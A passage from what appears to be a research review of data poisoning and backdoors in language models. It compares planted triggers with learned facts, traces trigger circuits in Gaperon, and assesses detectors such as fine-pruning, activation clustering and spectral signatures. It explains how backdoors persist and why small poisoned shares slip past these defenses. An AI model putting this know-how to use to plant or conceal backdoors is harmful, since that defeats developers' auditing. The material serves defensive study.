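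Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that runs commands in a terminal. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, the more effective of two triggers produced that command in at least one of 32 attempts on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Models trained without poisoned data never produced it.

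The poisoned share here is about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times what Souly and colleagues used. The lowest rate Hu and colleagues tried, 0.0005%, comes to 500,000 tokens, close to the earlier study's 420,000. At that rate, the 4-billion-parameter agent still ran the command on some prompts. This supports the claim that a very small share can leave a usable backdoor, but it doesn't replicate the finding that the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant. All three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment varies model size but not the amount of data.

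*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also finds that sensitivity to poisoning depends on model size and training progress. But its scaling curves measure performance on clean text, so they describe general damage to the model, not how well a trigger works.

### How many exposures a fact needs

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and estimated how many bits of knowledge they held. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, in whatever wording, and about 1 bit after 100. The 1,000 figure describes what it takes to fill a model to capacity. A model with room to spare can learn a single fact from far fewer exposures, though people sometimes read the result as saying that any fact takes 1,000.

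*What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) reports that models rarely learned facts inserted into natural text when they saw them eight times or fewer, and that recall rose between about 10 and 100 exposures. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, report a similar result for a model of 8 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. After 16 copies of an invented biography, the model could fill in a missing personal detail with close to 100% accuracy if the prompt supplied the rest of the biography. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the person's name.

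The number of documents needed to teach a fact depends on how one tests for it. Wei and colleagues could detect a change in the probability of Wikipedia passages after four copies, but saw word-for-word reproduction only from 16. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracks facts through pretraining, finds that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns and forgets, and suggests that the timing and wording of mentions may also matter.

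A fact therefore needs between ten and a few hundred exposures, and the trigger in Souly and colleagues' study needed between 100 and 250. The ranges overlap, and if anything the trigger needed more. Even if an auditor knew how many documents taught the model an association, they could not tell from that number whether it was planted.

### Whether other text dilutes a fact

*Hubble* is the most direct test of dilution. Wei and colleagues inserted book passages, biographies and exam questions into training data, assigning each item at random to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They trained models of the same size on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens containing the same insertions. On nearly every task, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger dataset memorized items less well, even though they appeared equally often in both datasets.

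*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much sharper effect in small models. The team mixed 320,000 invented biographies with web text and trained a 70-million-parameter model on the mixture. When biographies made up 25% of the data or less, the model learned almost none of them, and accuracy began to climb only above 30%. At a 20% share, accuracy stayed near zero even after the model had trained on each biography about 3,000 times.

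Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for a limited capacity. Suppose that a model can store M bits, and that its loss on web text falls with capacity as C + A·M^(−α). One more bit spent on web text then lowers that loss by Aα·M^(−α−1). One more bit spent on a fact lowers the loss in proportion to how often the training data calls for the fact. The model that minimizes total loss stores the fact only if its frequency exceeds a threshold:

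f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

Below the threshold, web text is a better use of the model's capacity than the fact is, however long training lasts. Larger models have already learned the most useful regularities of the web text, so using an extra bit of capacity on it helps them less, and rarer facts become worth storing. The exponent was 1.28 when predicted from the loss curves and 1.15 when calculated from the measured thresholds.

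Dilution does less harm to facts that a model sees often. When Allen-Zhu and Li made seven of every eight training tokens junk, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if it saw each fact 100 times, but only 1.3 if it saw each fact 1,000 times. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) describes a likely mechanism. A rare fact produces a helpful update when it appears, but many updates from unrelated text then move the same weights in other directions before the fact appears again.

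### Comparing triggers and facts on equal terms

It is tempting to conclude that facts dilute and triggers don't. But the experiments changed different things.

| Experiment | What grew | What stayed fixed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, four sizes | model and data, both about 22-fold | poisoned documents | trigger works equally well |
| Souly and colleagues, 600M and 2B | data, 4-fold | model, poisoned documents | trigger works equally well |
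| Hu and colleagues | model, about 7-fold | data, poisoned share | trigger works better |
| Wei and colleagues, 100B and 500B tokens | data, 5-fold | model, copies of each text | text memorized less |
| Wei and colleagues, 1B and 8B | model, 8-fold | data, copies of each text | text memorized better |

The main result on triggers comes from the first row, where larger models accompany larger datasets. Larger models also need fewer copies of a benign text, so the two changes could cancel out for facts too. The threshold of Gu and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how nearly they cancel. The number of exposures is the frequency multiplied by the amount of data, so if the data grows in proportion to the model, the measured exponent makes the number a fact needs proportional to M · M^(−1.15), or M^(−0.15). From 600 million to 13 billion parameters, that number would fall by a little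 over a third, so a fact that needed 200 exposures in the small model would need about 125 in the large one. In an experiment that tried only 100, 250 and 500 documents, both models would fail to learn the fact at 100 and learn it at 250, so the number needed would appear constant. This calculation is only a guide, because the theory assumes models trained until they can improve no further, but it gives no reason to expect ordinary facts to fail where the trigger succeeded.

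The second row is a fairer comparison with *Hubble*. At 600 million parameters, Souly and colleagues used between 6 and 24 billion tokens. If the requirement grew in proportion to the data, a model that needs more than 100 documents at 6 billion tokens would need more than 400 at 24 billion. But 250 were enough at 24 billion, so the trigger dilutes less than proportionally. *Hubble* establishes that facts dilute to some extent, but not that they dilute proportionally. Its measures are also more sensitive, since they include the exact probability of a text at six levels of repetition. A mild dilution of the trigger would be hard to see in a model whose perplexity already rises to four times the threshold for success.

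Fine-tuning provides the best evidence that triggers resist dilution, because a hundredfold increase in clean data hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed to implant one. But Souly and colleagues didn't insert a harmless association, such as a new product code, into the same runs, so nobody knows whether it would have resisted dilution equally well.

### Why a trigger may hold up better

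If triggers do resist dilution better than typical facts, several features of the usual trigger could explain this, even if networks learn triggers and facts in the same way.

Hardly any clean document contains a made-up trigger, so hardly any teaches the model to respond to it in another way. The names and cities in the invented biographies share words with a great deal of other text, and each of those other uses can push the weights in a different direction. The lack of competing uses can't be the main reason in every case, though. Hu and colleagues compared a string of characters that doesn't occur in ordinary text with an ordinary-looking trigger, a file path containing a company's name. The file path was far more effective in the largest agent, at 92.7% against 10.5%. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because the file path was part of the user's request while the rare string usually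 sat in a block of text attached to it. Putting the rare string on its own at a random position raised its figure only to 12.5%.

The target behavior also requires little new information. A birth date in the biographies of Allen-Zhu and Li takes about 16 bits to specify, and the model has to store those bits for each person. A model that can already write German only has to learn when to do so. The poisoned documents repeat the same association in many contexts, and each contains hundreds of tokens of German or gibberish, whereas a biography states a birth date in a few tokens. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviors need more documents. The high poisoning rates in the agent experiments are some evidence that they do, although those backdoors also had to persist through a second stage of training.

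Clean data can even strengthen a trigger by showing the model what happens in its absence. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps had no such effect.

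Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the number task contributes a signal of size 3 and the name a signal of size 1, and that the model weights them to produce a combined "German" score of 1. Training tends to favor small weights, and the smallest that work are 0.3 for the task and 0.1 for the name, since 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1. An unrelated question that mentions Michael then scores only 0.1. Clean lists contain the task and should score 0, which forces the weight on the task toward 0 and the weight on the name toward 1, so the name alone becomes enough to produce the "German" score.

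The clean data has to resemble the poisoned data for this to work well. Unrelated instruction data weakened the effect, which is closer to ordinary dilution. Every dataset in the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues had this kind of contrast, with as many harmful requests refused without the trigger as answered with it. Adding harmless examples left that contrast intact.

None of these advantages requires an attacker. Allen-Zhu and Li found that junk data reduced a model's capacity by a factor of 20, but only by a factor of 2 when a special token preceded every useful document. That token is a benign cue that never appears in the junk. A product code that appears in no other text and always leads to the same kind of answer would have the same advantage. A near-constant count is therefore weak evidence about how a model learned an association, because it fits both a trigger learned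 the way the model learns facts and a simple switch between two behaviors the model already had.

### What later clean training removes

Triggers and facts both fade when training continues without them. In *Hubble*, 1-billion-parameter models trained on the inserted texts only during the first quarter of training no longer showed any memorization of them at the end. Texts inserted during the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread over the whole run.

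When Souly and colleagues continued training their poisoned Pythia models on clean text, attack success declined slowly. In the run with five fully poisoned batches, it fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean training steps, so most of the decline came early. Near-trigger accuracy, which the poisoning had lowered, recovered quickly, so the backdoor became weaker but more precise. Backdoors that all started near 100% attack success faded at different rates depending on how the team had mixed the poisoned examples into the batches, and their ranking by attack success could change as training continued.

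The amounts of clean training differ too much to conclude from this that triggers last longer than facts. The main Pythia runs continued for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens, while the forgotten texts in *Hubble* were followed by 75 billion tokens of other material. Souly and colleagues followed the decay further in fine-tuning, where about 100,000 clean examples brought the Llama backdoor close to zero.

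Clean examples work faster when they train the model against the target behavior. To imitate safety training, the same team fine-tuned its German-switching models to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples cut attack success in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and a similar treatment nearly eliminated it in Pythia. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training, which rewards harmless answers over harmful ones, deactivated a backdoor that produced harmful answers. Hu and colleagues trained their agents on preference data from the same harmlessness collection, but attack success in the 4-billion-parameter model fell only from 92.0% to 91.3%. Their backdoor ran a terminal command, which conversations about harmless answers seldom involve.

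Planted content without a trigger can fade as well. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), the poisoned documents made models prefer one named entity over another in any context. After instruction fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. By contrast, the agent backdoors of Hu and colleagues were strongest in the largest model after clean training. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but one possible reason is that instruction data often brings out a general preference and almost never contains the trigger.

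## Whether triggers and facts are stored differently in the network

The number of documents behind an association is weak evidence of whether somebody planted it, so the next step is to examine the network itself. In both fact recall and planted triggers, early layers combine several tokens into one internal signal, and later layers turn that signal into output. Researchers have found differences between the two, but most of these could be due to the kind of output or how the content entered training.

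### How a model recalls a fact

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, keeps a running list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens through many units, called heads, that work in parallel. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately. Both add their results to the list, so for token i at layer l,

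x(i, l) = x(i, l − 1) + attention(i, l) + feed-forward(i, l)

The model predicts the next word from the last token's list alone, so anything relevant has to reach that token first.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this process in two models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on about 1,200 factual statements each. For example, the models complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple" in three steps:

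1. In the early layers, the parts of the name come together at its last token, "Music". The feed-forward parts act as a lookup table: they respond to the name and add information associated with it.
2. Information about the relation, "is owned by", moves to the last token, "by".
3. In the upper layers, attention heads use the relation to pick out the owner from the information at "Music" and carry it to "by", where the model predicts "Apple".

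Geva and colleagues tested how information moves by preventing the last token from attending to other tokens in a few neighboring layers at a time. Blocking its attention to the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the remaining words lowered it by 35 to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers.

Researchers tested the lookup step by converting the vector at the last token of the name into the 50 words it most strongly suggested. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half of the words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For the average of the name's initial token vectors, before any layer had processed them, the share was only 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J.

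This account doesn't cover every fact or model. Geva and colleagues found that attention heads extracted the answer in about 70% of predictions. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward parts matter in GPT-style models, but finds that models based on Alibaba's Qwen hold factual associations more in attention. An auditor therefore can't assume an association was planted because it departs from the GPT-2 pattern.

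### How a planted trigger works

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the Latin phrase that makes the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model continue English text in French. They modeled their analysis on that of Geva and colleagues and also describe three phases.

Their main tool is activation patching. They run the model once with the trigger and once with the trigger's tokens replaced by noise, which returns the output to English. They then repeat the noisy run but copy in one component's activations from the triggered run. The score is the model's average preference for a set of French words over a set of English ones, and the result is

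recovery = (patched score − noisy score) / (triggered score − noisy score)

For example, with made-up numbers, a triggered score of 5 and a noisy score of −1 differ by 6 points. If patching one component raises the noisy score to 2, that component recovers 3 of those 6 points, or 50% of the effect.

Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 of the model's 32 combine the trigger's nine tokens at the last token of the phrase. No single head recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten most important heads together recovered 20 to 25%. The order of tokens within each word matters a lot. With the real trigger, 98% of prompts favored French, compared with 12% when the team shuffled all nine tokens. The order of the three words matters less. The trigger worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible orders and 70% of the time in the sixth, the full reversal. Kulumba and colleagues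 suggest that the heads first assemble each word and then add the words together, since a sum doesn't depend on order.

The signal then stays at the last token through the middle layers. The team trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to tell French text from English. In layers 17 to 26, the probes labeled triggered prompts as English, even though disrupting the last token at any of those layers stopped the switch to French. The feed-forward part of the last layer then turns the signal into a higher probability of French words. This part recovered about 62% of the effect, roughly three times as much as any other component.

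Two differences from fact recall stand out, but neither is good evidence that networks store triggers in a special way. The first is that the last feed-forward part contributes most to producing French, whereas attention heads extract "Apple" from "Beats Music is owned by". But the trigger was always at the end of the prompt, so the same token collected the phrase and predicted the next word. In the Beats Music prompt, these are different tokens, and only attention can move information between them. A fair comparison would put the trigger earlier in the prompt or use a fact whose prompt ends with the name.

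The other difference is that the language probes don't detect the trigger's signal in the middle layers. Kulumba and colleagues interpret this as a signal at right angles to the model's ordinary direction for French, but they also found that this direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29. The probes were trained on French sentences, while the triggered prompts are in English and only the requested output is French. The probes might also classify an ordinary English request to answer in French as English, but Kulumba and colleagues didn't test one.

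### Which parts belong to the trigger

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* whether Gaperon's triggers use the same attention heads as ordinary French and German. They found the trigger heads by comparing each real trigger with ten invented Latin phrases of the same length, and the language heads by comparing English passages with their translations. In models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the top ten trigger heads and the top ten language heads had between three and six in common, compared with almost none expected by chance.

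The overlap suggests that the trigger activates components the model already had for writing French. A harmless phrase that reliably leads to French would probably use the same heads. The invented phrases don't test this, because the model had never learned a response to them. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that defenses looking for abnormal internal activity may miss such triggers, and they leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

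If the output machinery is shared, anything distinctive is more likely to be in the part that recognizes the phrase. Antoun and colleagues looked for that part with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They tested whether each feature detects the trigger and, separately, whether it controls the switch to French or German.

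At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature in the attention output perfectly separated triggered prompts from the comparison texts. But removing the features selected from the attention-output autoencoder didn't reduce French output, and amplifying them produced French in only 1% of ordinary prompts. Features in the running list had much larger effects. Removing a selected set of them cut French output on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and amplifying one made 89% of ordinary prompts continue in French.

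A feature that controls the behavior may be unrelated to the trigger. Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text with every trigger removed. These autoencoders still contained a feature that switched 91% of ordinary prompts to French and another that switched 93% to German. Both are probably general language features that the model would have had without a backdoor.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, some features detected both the French and the German trigger. They appeared in 13 of the 27 layers that could be compared, while the 1-billion-parameter model had no such features. The study did not include a harmless Latin phrase repeated as often as the triggers, so it does not show whether these features respond only to planted triggers.

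*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) builds on the idea that backdoors with different triggers but the same task share internal mechanisms. The defender plants a known backdoor to interfere with an unknown one. To compare the two, the study subtracts the activations on a clean prompt from those on the same prompt with a trigger, which removes much of the prompt's influence. Here too, the sharing could come from the task, since two jailbreak triggers both have to get past the model's safety training even if the network recognizes them in different ways.

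Other backdoors depend more heavily on individual heads than Gaperon's does. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling one head in a critical layer reduced attack success by 38 to 60% in a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Part of the difference may come from how the heads were tested. Kulumba and colleagues restored one head in a run without the trigger, which shows how much that head can do alone. *Backdoor Collapse* disabled one head in a run with the trigger, which shows how much the rest of the network depends on it. These tests can give different results for the same head, because a backdoor can require a head that has little effect by itself.

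*SafeSeek* (2026) describes a method by Yu and colleagues (2025) that also scores heads by the effect of removing them. It then combines the important heads into a single direction in the activations, and adding or subtracting that direction strengthens or weakens the backdoor. The method locates the backdoor well enough to control it, but researchers can steer ordinary behaviors in a similar way, as with the French features.

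Khilar found that the most visible trace of a trigger may not be what makes it work. After Khilar restored the original values of all the early weights that the detection method reads, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. Restoring any four neighboring layers didn't remove the backdoor either, although the first eight layers together were necessary for it. The trigger therefore seems to have several redundant routes through the early layers.

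The BadEdit attack, which Khilar discusses, implants triggers by adapting methods for editing single facts. The same kinds of weights can therefore hold either a trigger or a fact, but this doesn't show that ordinary training stores both in the same place.

### Telling inserted facts from learned ones

Another approach is to test whether inserted content of any kind looks different from what the model learned in ordinary pretraining. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained classifiers to recognize edited facts from a model's internal activations and output probabilities. The classifiers worked reliably across two language models, four editing methods and two datasets, even with little training data. But the editing methods either changed the model directly or trained a second network to change it, and an attacker who publishes poisoned web pages does neither. The classifiers also learned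 to recognize edits in general, which include a developer's corrections of outdated facts.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested false facts that a model learns from documents. For each one, they generated 40,000 varied documents consistent with it, such as news articles and textbook passages, and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the mixture. The facts ranged from plausible recent news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

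They first trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the implanted facts. For all but the most absurd of these, the probe tended to label the implanted falsehood as true and the real fact as false. By this measure, the documents had changed how the model represented both.

A stricter test used a smaller Llama model with 20 implanted false facts, 20 implanted true facts, and 20 facts that the researchers hadn't implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts to separate false from true, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. The probe identified most of the false facts but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended. It also missed three of the five false but conceivable facts about earlier events.

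The implanted true facts are close to the matched controls that backdoor studies lack. They entered the model in the same way as the false ones, so a probe that only recognized inserted material would have labeled them false too. Leaving them out of the probe's training helped it catch more of the conceivable falsehoods about earlier events, which suggests some of the gain came from recognizing inserted material.

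Even the stricter probe may have relied on something other than falsehood. Slocum and colleagues examined its components and found some that respond to hypothetical situations and others that respond to how normal a statement seems. The generated documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, which the probe could have used. It might therefore flag a true but astonishing discovery as false and miss a plausible lie about a company.

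Truth probes are also limited because a trigger's rule may be neither true nor false. "Continue in French after this phrase," for example, makes no claim about the world. A probe for conflict with existing knowledge might help detect planted misinformation, but there is little reason to expect it to detect a language switch or a command that runs only after a trigger.

### Traces of narrow training

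An auditor who compares a model with its earlier version may find a clear signature of an inserted behavior. Malicious content may have caused the signature, but any content might leave the same one if developers added it late in training, on a narrow topic and with many repetitions. Most planted backdoors in research models are both malicious and trained this way.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the second explanation. It covers 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, none of which had a backdoor that needed a trigger. The models were built from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave bad advice on subjects such as medicine or investing, six played a word-guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats.

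The team ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 web passages unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the difference across passages. They converted these averages into words and also added them to the model's activations while it generated text. The words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for the model trained to favor cats, and "stocks", "options" and "investments" for the one trained on risky financial advice. Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of the top words were relevant to the fine-tuning.

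The team then gave these activation results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. With the results and five test prompts, GPT-5 identified the general subject for 91% of the models. Without the results, it did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. It scored at least four out of five on specific details for 30% of the models with the results, compared with 1% without them.

The traces appeared after training on harmless subjects as well as harmful ones. They reveal the topic of the training, which may help an auditor decide where to look, but they don't show whether anyone meant harm.

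Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document concerns baking, a model can reduce its errors by always leaning toward baking, even before it has processed the prompt. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along the average difference with the original model's values. This made three fine-tuned models worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, as the overfitting explanation implies. Two of them also became better at predicting ordinary web text. The third became slightly worse, but replacing unrelated directions had a similar effect on it.

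The breadth of the training data also affects how strong a trace it leaves. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace, and fine-tuning on a moderately broad domain left a weaker trace than narrow fine-tuning did. When a model went through chat training and then narrow training, the narrow subject was still readable in a comparison with the version from before both stages. This fits the idea that later training leaves a stronger trace, but the researchers didn't put the same narrow documents earlier in training, so the effect of timing alone is unknown.

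### Mixing inserted data with ordinary data

To separate the effect of content from that of narrow training data, Minder and colleagues kept the same 40,000 documents about a false fact and added different amounts of ordinary web text. Even one web document for every ten about the false fact substantially weakened the traces. With equal amounts, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject. With two web documents for every one about the false fact, text that the models wrote when steered with the average difference was about as unlike the fine-tuning data as their normal output.

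The inserted facts were the same throughout, so their falsehood can't explain why the traces disappeared. But mixing in web text also made the models learn the facts less well, especially a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, whose traces vanished at the smallest dose. Using fewer inserted documents also weakened both the traces and the false fact. In such cases, the traces are harder to detect partly because the model has learned the fact less well.

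Slocum and colleagues used equal amounts of inserted and ordinary text in their main experiments, and the model still acted on most of the false facts. Their stricter probe also used this mix and still detected the less plausible falsehoods. Mixing in ordinary text can therefore remove the constant bias toward a topic without removing either the fact or every difference in how the model represents it.

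Triggered examples planted in pretraining are mixed far more thoroughly with other text, so a method that depends on a constant bias toward one subject would probably find nothing in the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned. Gaperon's developers also planted their triggers during pretraining, and triggered examples make up only about 0.02% of the text that Antoun and colleagues sampled from the training mixture. The triggers still work and have recognizable internal features. But researchers chose those features by running the model on prompts that contained the trigger, which an auditor who doesn't know the phrase can't do.

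## Defenses that look for dormant units and unusual activations

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can look for parts of a network that ordinary inputs never use, or for training examples whose activations are unlike the rest. Three defenses published in 2018 took these approaches, and later detectors build on them. All three come from work on classifiers, mostly of images, which learn far fewer rare associations than language models do.

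### Fine-pruning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, reason that a backdoored network must have spare capacity, since it learns the attacker's rule without getting worse at its task. Earlier work had found that triggered images activate neurons that stay dormant on clean ones. The defense removes those neurons:

1. Run the network on clean validation inputs and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, which combines the visual patterns found by earlier layers.
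2. Remove neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on the validation inputs falls below a set limit.
3. Retrain the remaining network briefly on clean data.

The team tried this on a face recognizer with a sunglasses trigger, a speech recognizer with a noise-pattern trigger, and a traffic-sign detector with a sticky-note trigger. The table gives attack success rates.

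| Network | No defense | Pruning only | Retraining only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

Attack success dropped sharply only after pruning had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. Retraining alone often failed because it changes only the weights of neurons that the training inputs activate, and clean inputs leave the backdoor's neurons dormant. An attacker who expects pruning can defeat it by making the backdoor use neurons that the model also needs for clean inputs. Retraining can then change those neurons' weights, and combining pruning with retraining cut the success rates of such attacks to 0%, 0% and 37%.

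Defenses that look for dormant units implicitly assume that the validation inputs cover everything the network should legitimately do. This is nearly true for a face recognizer that identifies 1,283 known people, because a defender can collect pictures of all of them. But no validation set covers every name, code and quotation that a language model has learned, so a neuron that is inactive on the validation set may be needed to recall one of them.

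### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, examine the training examples instead of the neurons. A network may give the same answer to a real speed-limit sign and to a stop sign with the attacker's sticker, but for different reasons, so its activations should differ. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, records the last hidden layer's activations for every example, and sorts the examples by class. Within each class, the defender reduces the activations to ten dimensions and splits them into two clusters with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearer of two centers and moves each center to the average of its points.

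In one test, the team added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labeled them negative. The method split the negative class into clusters of 4,798 and 479 reviews. The characteristic words of the smaller cluster included "good", "fun" and the signature. The method identified the poisoned reviews with 100% accuracy.

Because k-means always returns two clusters, the defender needs another test to decide whether either is poisoned. The defender can compare their sizes, since clean classes split no more unevenly than 70/30 in these experiments. The most reliable test was to train a new network without one of the clusters and then use it to classify the removed examples. When the removed cluster consisted of handwritten nines labeled as zeros, the new network classified 90% of them as nines. When the cluster consisted of genuine zeros, it classified 96% of them as zeros.

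The method assumes that a network doesn't learn distinctions within a class. Chen and colleagues tested this by merging sevens, eights and nines into a single class and adding poisoned images of other digits. The method still isolated the poisoned images. They suggest that training never required the network to tell the merged digits apart, so their activations stayed close together.

A language model has no comparable classes. A defender could group passages by the token that comes next, but the passages before any common token differ in language, subject and format. The model learns those differences because they help it predict, so splitting a group in two would probably separate English from program code before it separated poisoned text from clean. Retraining without the suspect cluster wouldn't help either, because a new model that had never seen a firm's product code couldn't supply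 the product's description. The benign documents would therefore fail the test, as the poisoned ones do.

The method also has trouble with some image data. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 images separate poorly when the trigger is a single pixel. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied the method to natural backdoors, using the silhouette score, which measures how cleanly the two clusters separate. Sets that included triggered images scored no higher than clean sets, and many clean sets were among the highest scoring. The method therefore missed the natural backdoors and would have raised false alarms.

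### Spectral signatures

The third defense, from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also works one class at a time. It finds the direction in which a class's activations vary most and scores each example by how far out it lies along that direction. Let r₁, …, rₙ be the internal representations of the examples in a class and r̄ their mean. After subtracting the mean from each, the defender computes the top singular vector v, the direction along which the sum of squared projections is largest. The score of example i is

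τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

The defender deletes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model. The number to delete is 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned examples that the class might contain.

A made-up class with four clean examples and one poisoned one shows the arithmetic. Their mean is (0, 1).

| Example | Representation | Centered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 1 |
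| Clean | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Clean | (2, 0) | (2, −1) | 1 |
| Clean | (−2, 0) | (−2, −1) | 1 |
| Poisoned | (0, 5) | (0, 4) | 16 |

The squared centered values sum to 10 for the first coordinate and 20 for the second. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, so v is (0, 1). Each score is therefore the square of the second centered value, and the poisoned example's score stands out clearly.

Now suppose the class has ten copies of each clean example and still only one poisoned example. The sums become 100 and about 24, so v switches to (1, 0). The clean examples now score 1 or 4, and the poisoned one scores 0, the lowest in the class. The poisoned example is as far from the clean ones as before, but it is now too small a share of the data to determine the main direction.

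Tran and colleagues prove a condition that rules this out. If the poisoned examples make up a share ε of the class, and neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, the method works when the means μ of the two groups satisfy

‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may work with a smaller gap. On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images, or 5% of one class, were enough to implant a backdoor. Adding poisoned pictures of planes to the bird class raised its top singular value from 1,194 to 1,613. Deleting the highest-scoring images and retraining brought the error rate on triggered images to within one percentage point of a clean network's. But the algorithm deletes examples from every class. If it allows for 250 poisoned images per class, it would delete 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 images in total, to remove 250 poisoned ones.

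### Why 250 documents need not stand out

In Souly and colleagues' largest run, 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data. Tran and colleagues' guarantee requires the mean representations of clean and poisoned examples to be about 11σ apart when 5% of the data is poisoned, and about 1,900σ apart at 0.00016%. The guarantee is useless at that scale, although a cluster of poisoned examples might still be visible.

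A defender could try to restore the larger share of poisoned documents by dividing the corpus into small groups. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) studies models trained on labeled code, where the labels can define the groups. Pretraining text has no labels, so the defender would have to group documents by topic or style. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the corpus would contain about 155 million documents, or 31,000 groups of 5,000. In the best case, all 250 poisoned documents would be in the same group, but the defender wouldn't know which one. Deleting 375 documents from each group would remove nearly 12 million in total.

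Clusters of benign documents would also affect the top singular vector. A small cluster of m documents at distance d from the rest adds about md² to the sum of squares along its own direction. Clusters of 250 similar documents are probably common on the web, such as one firm's product pages or one season of match reports. Among clusters of equal size, the one farthest from the rest has the most influence on the top singular vector, but a larger cluster can have more influence even if it is closer. For example, 2,500 documents at a third of the distance outweigh 250 at the full distance. Corrupted files and tables of numbers, like gibberish, are far from ordinary prose. Nothing in the method would rank 250 pages with a product code and an equally odd fixed description below 250 pages with a trigger and a hostile sentence.

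This problem arises even when the attacker does not try to hide the poisoned documents. Latent separability also fails against attackers who plan for it.

### Units that ordinary text leaves silent

Fine-pruning would run into a similar problem because language models have many dormant units even when they have no backdoor. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) recorded which feed-forward neurons activate in OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These neurons output exactly zero when inactive, so the team didn't need to choose a threshold for counting them as inactive. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the neurons never activated across more than 20 million tokens of varied text.

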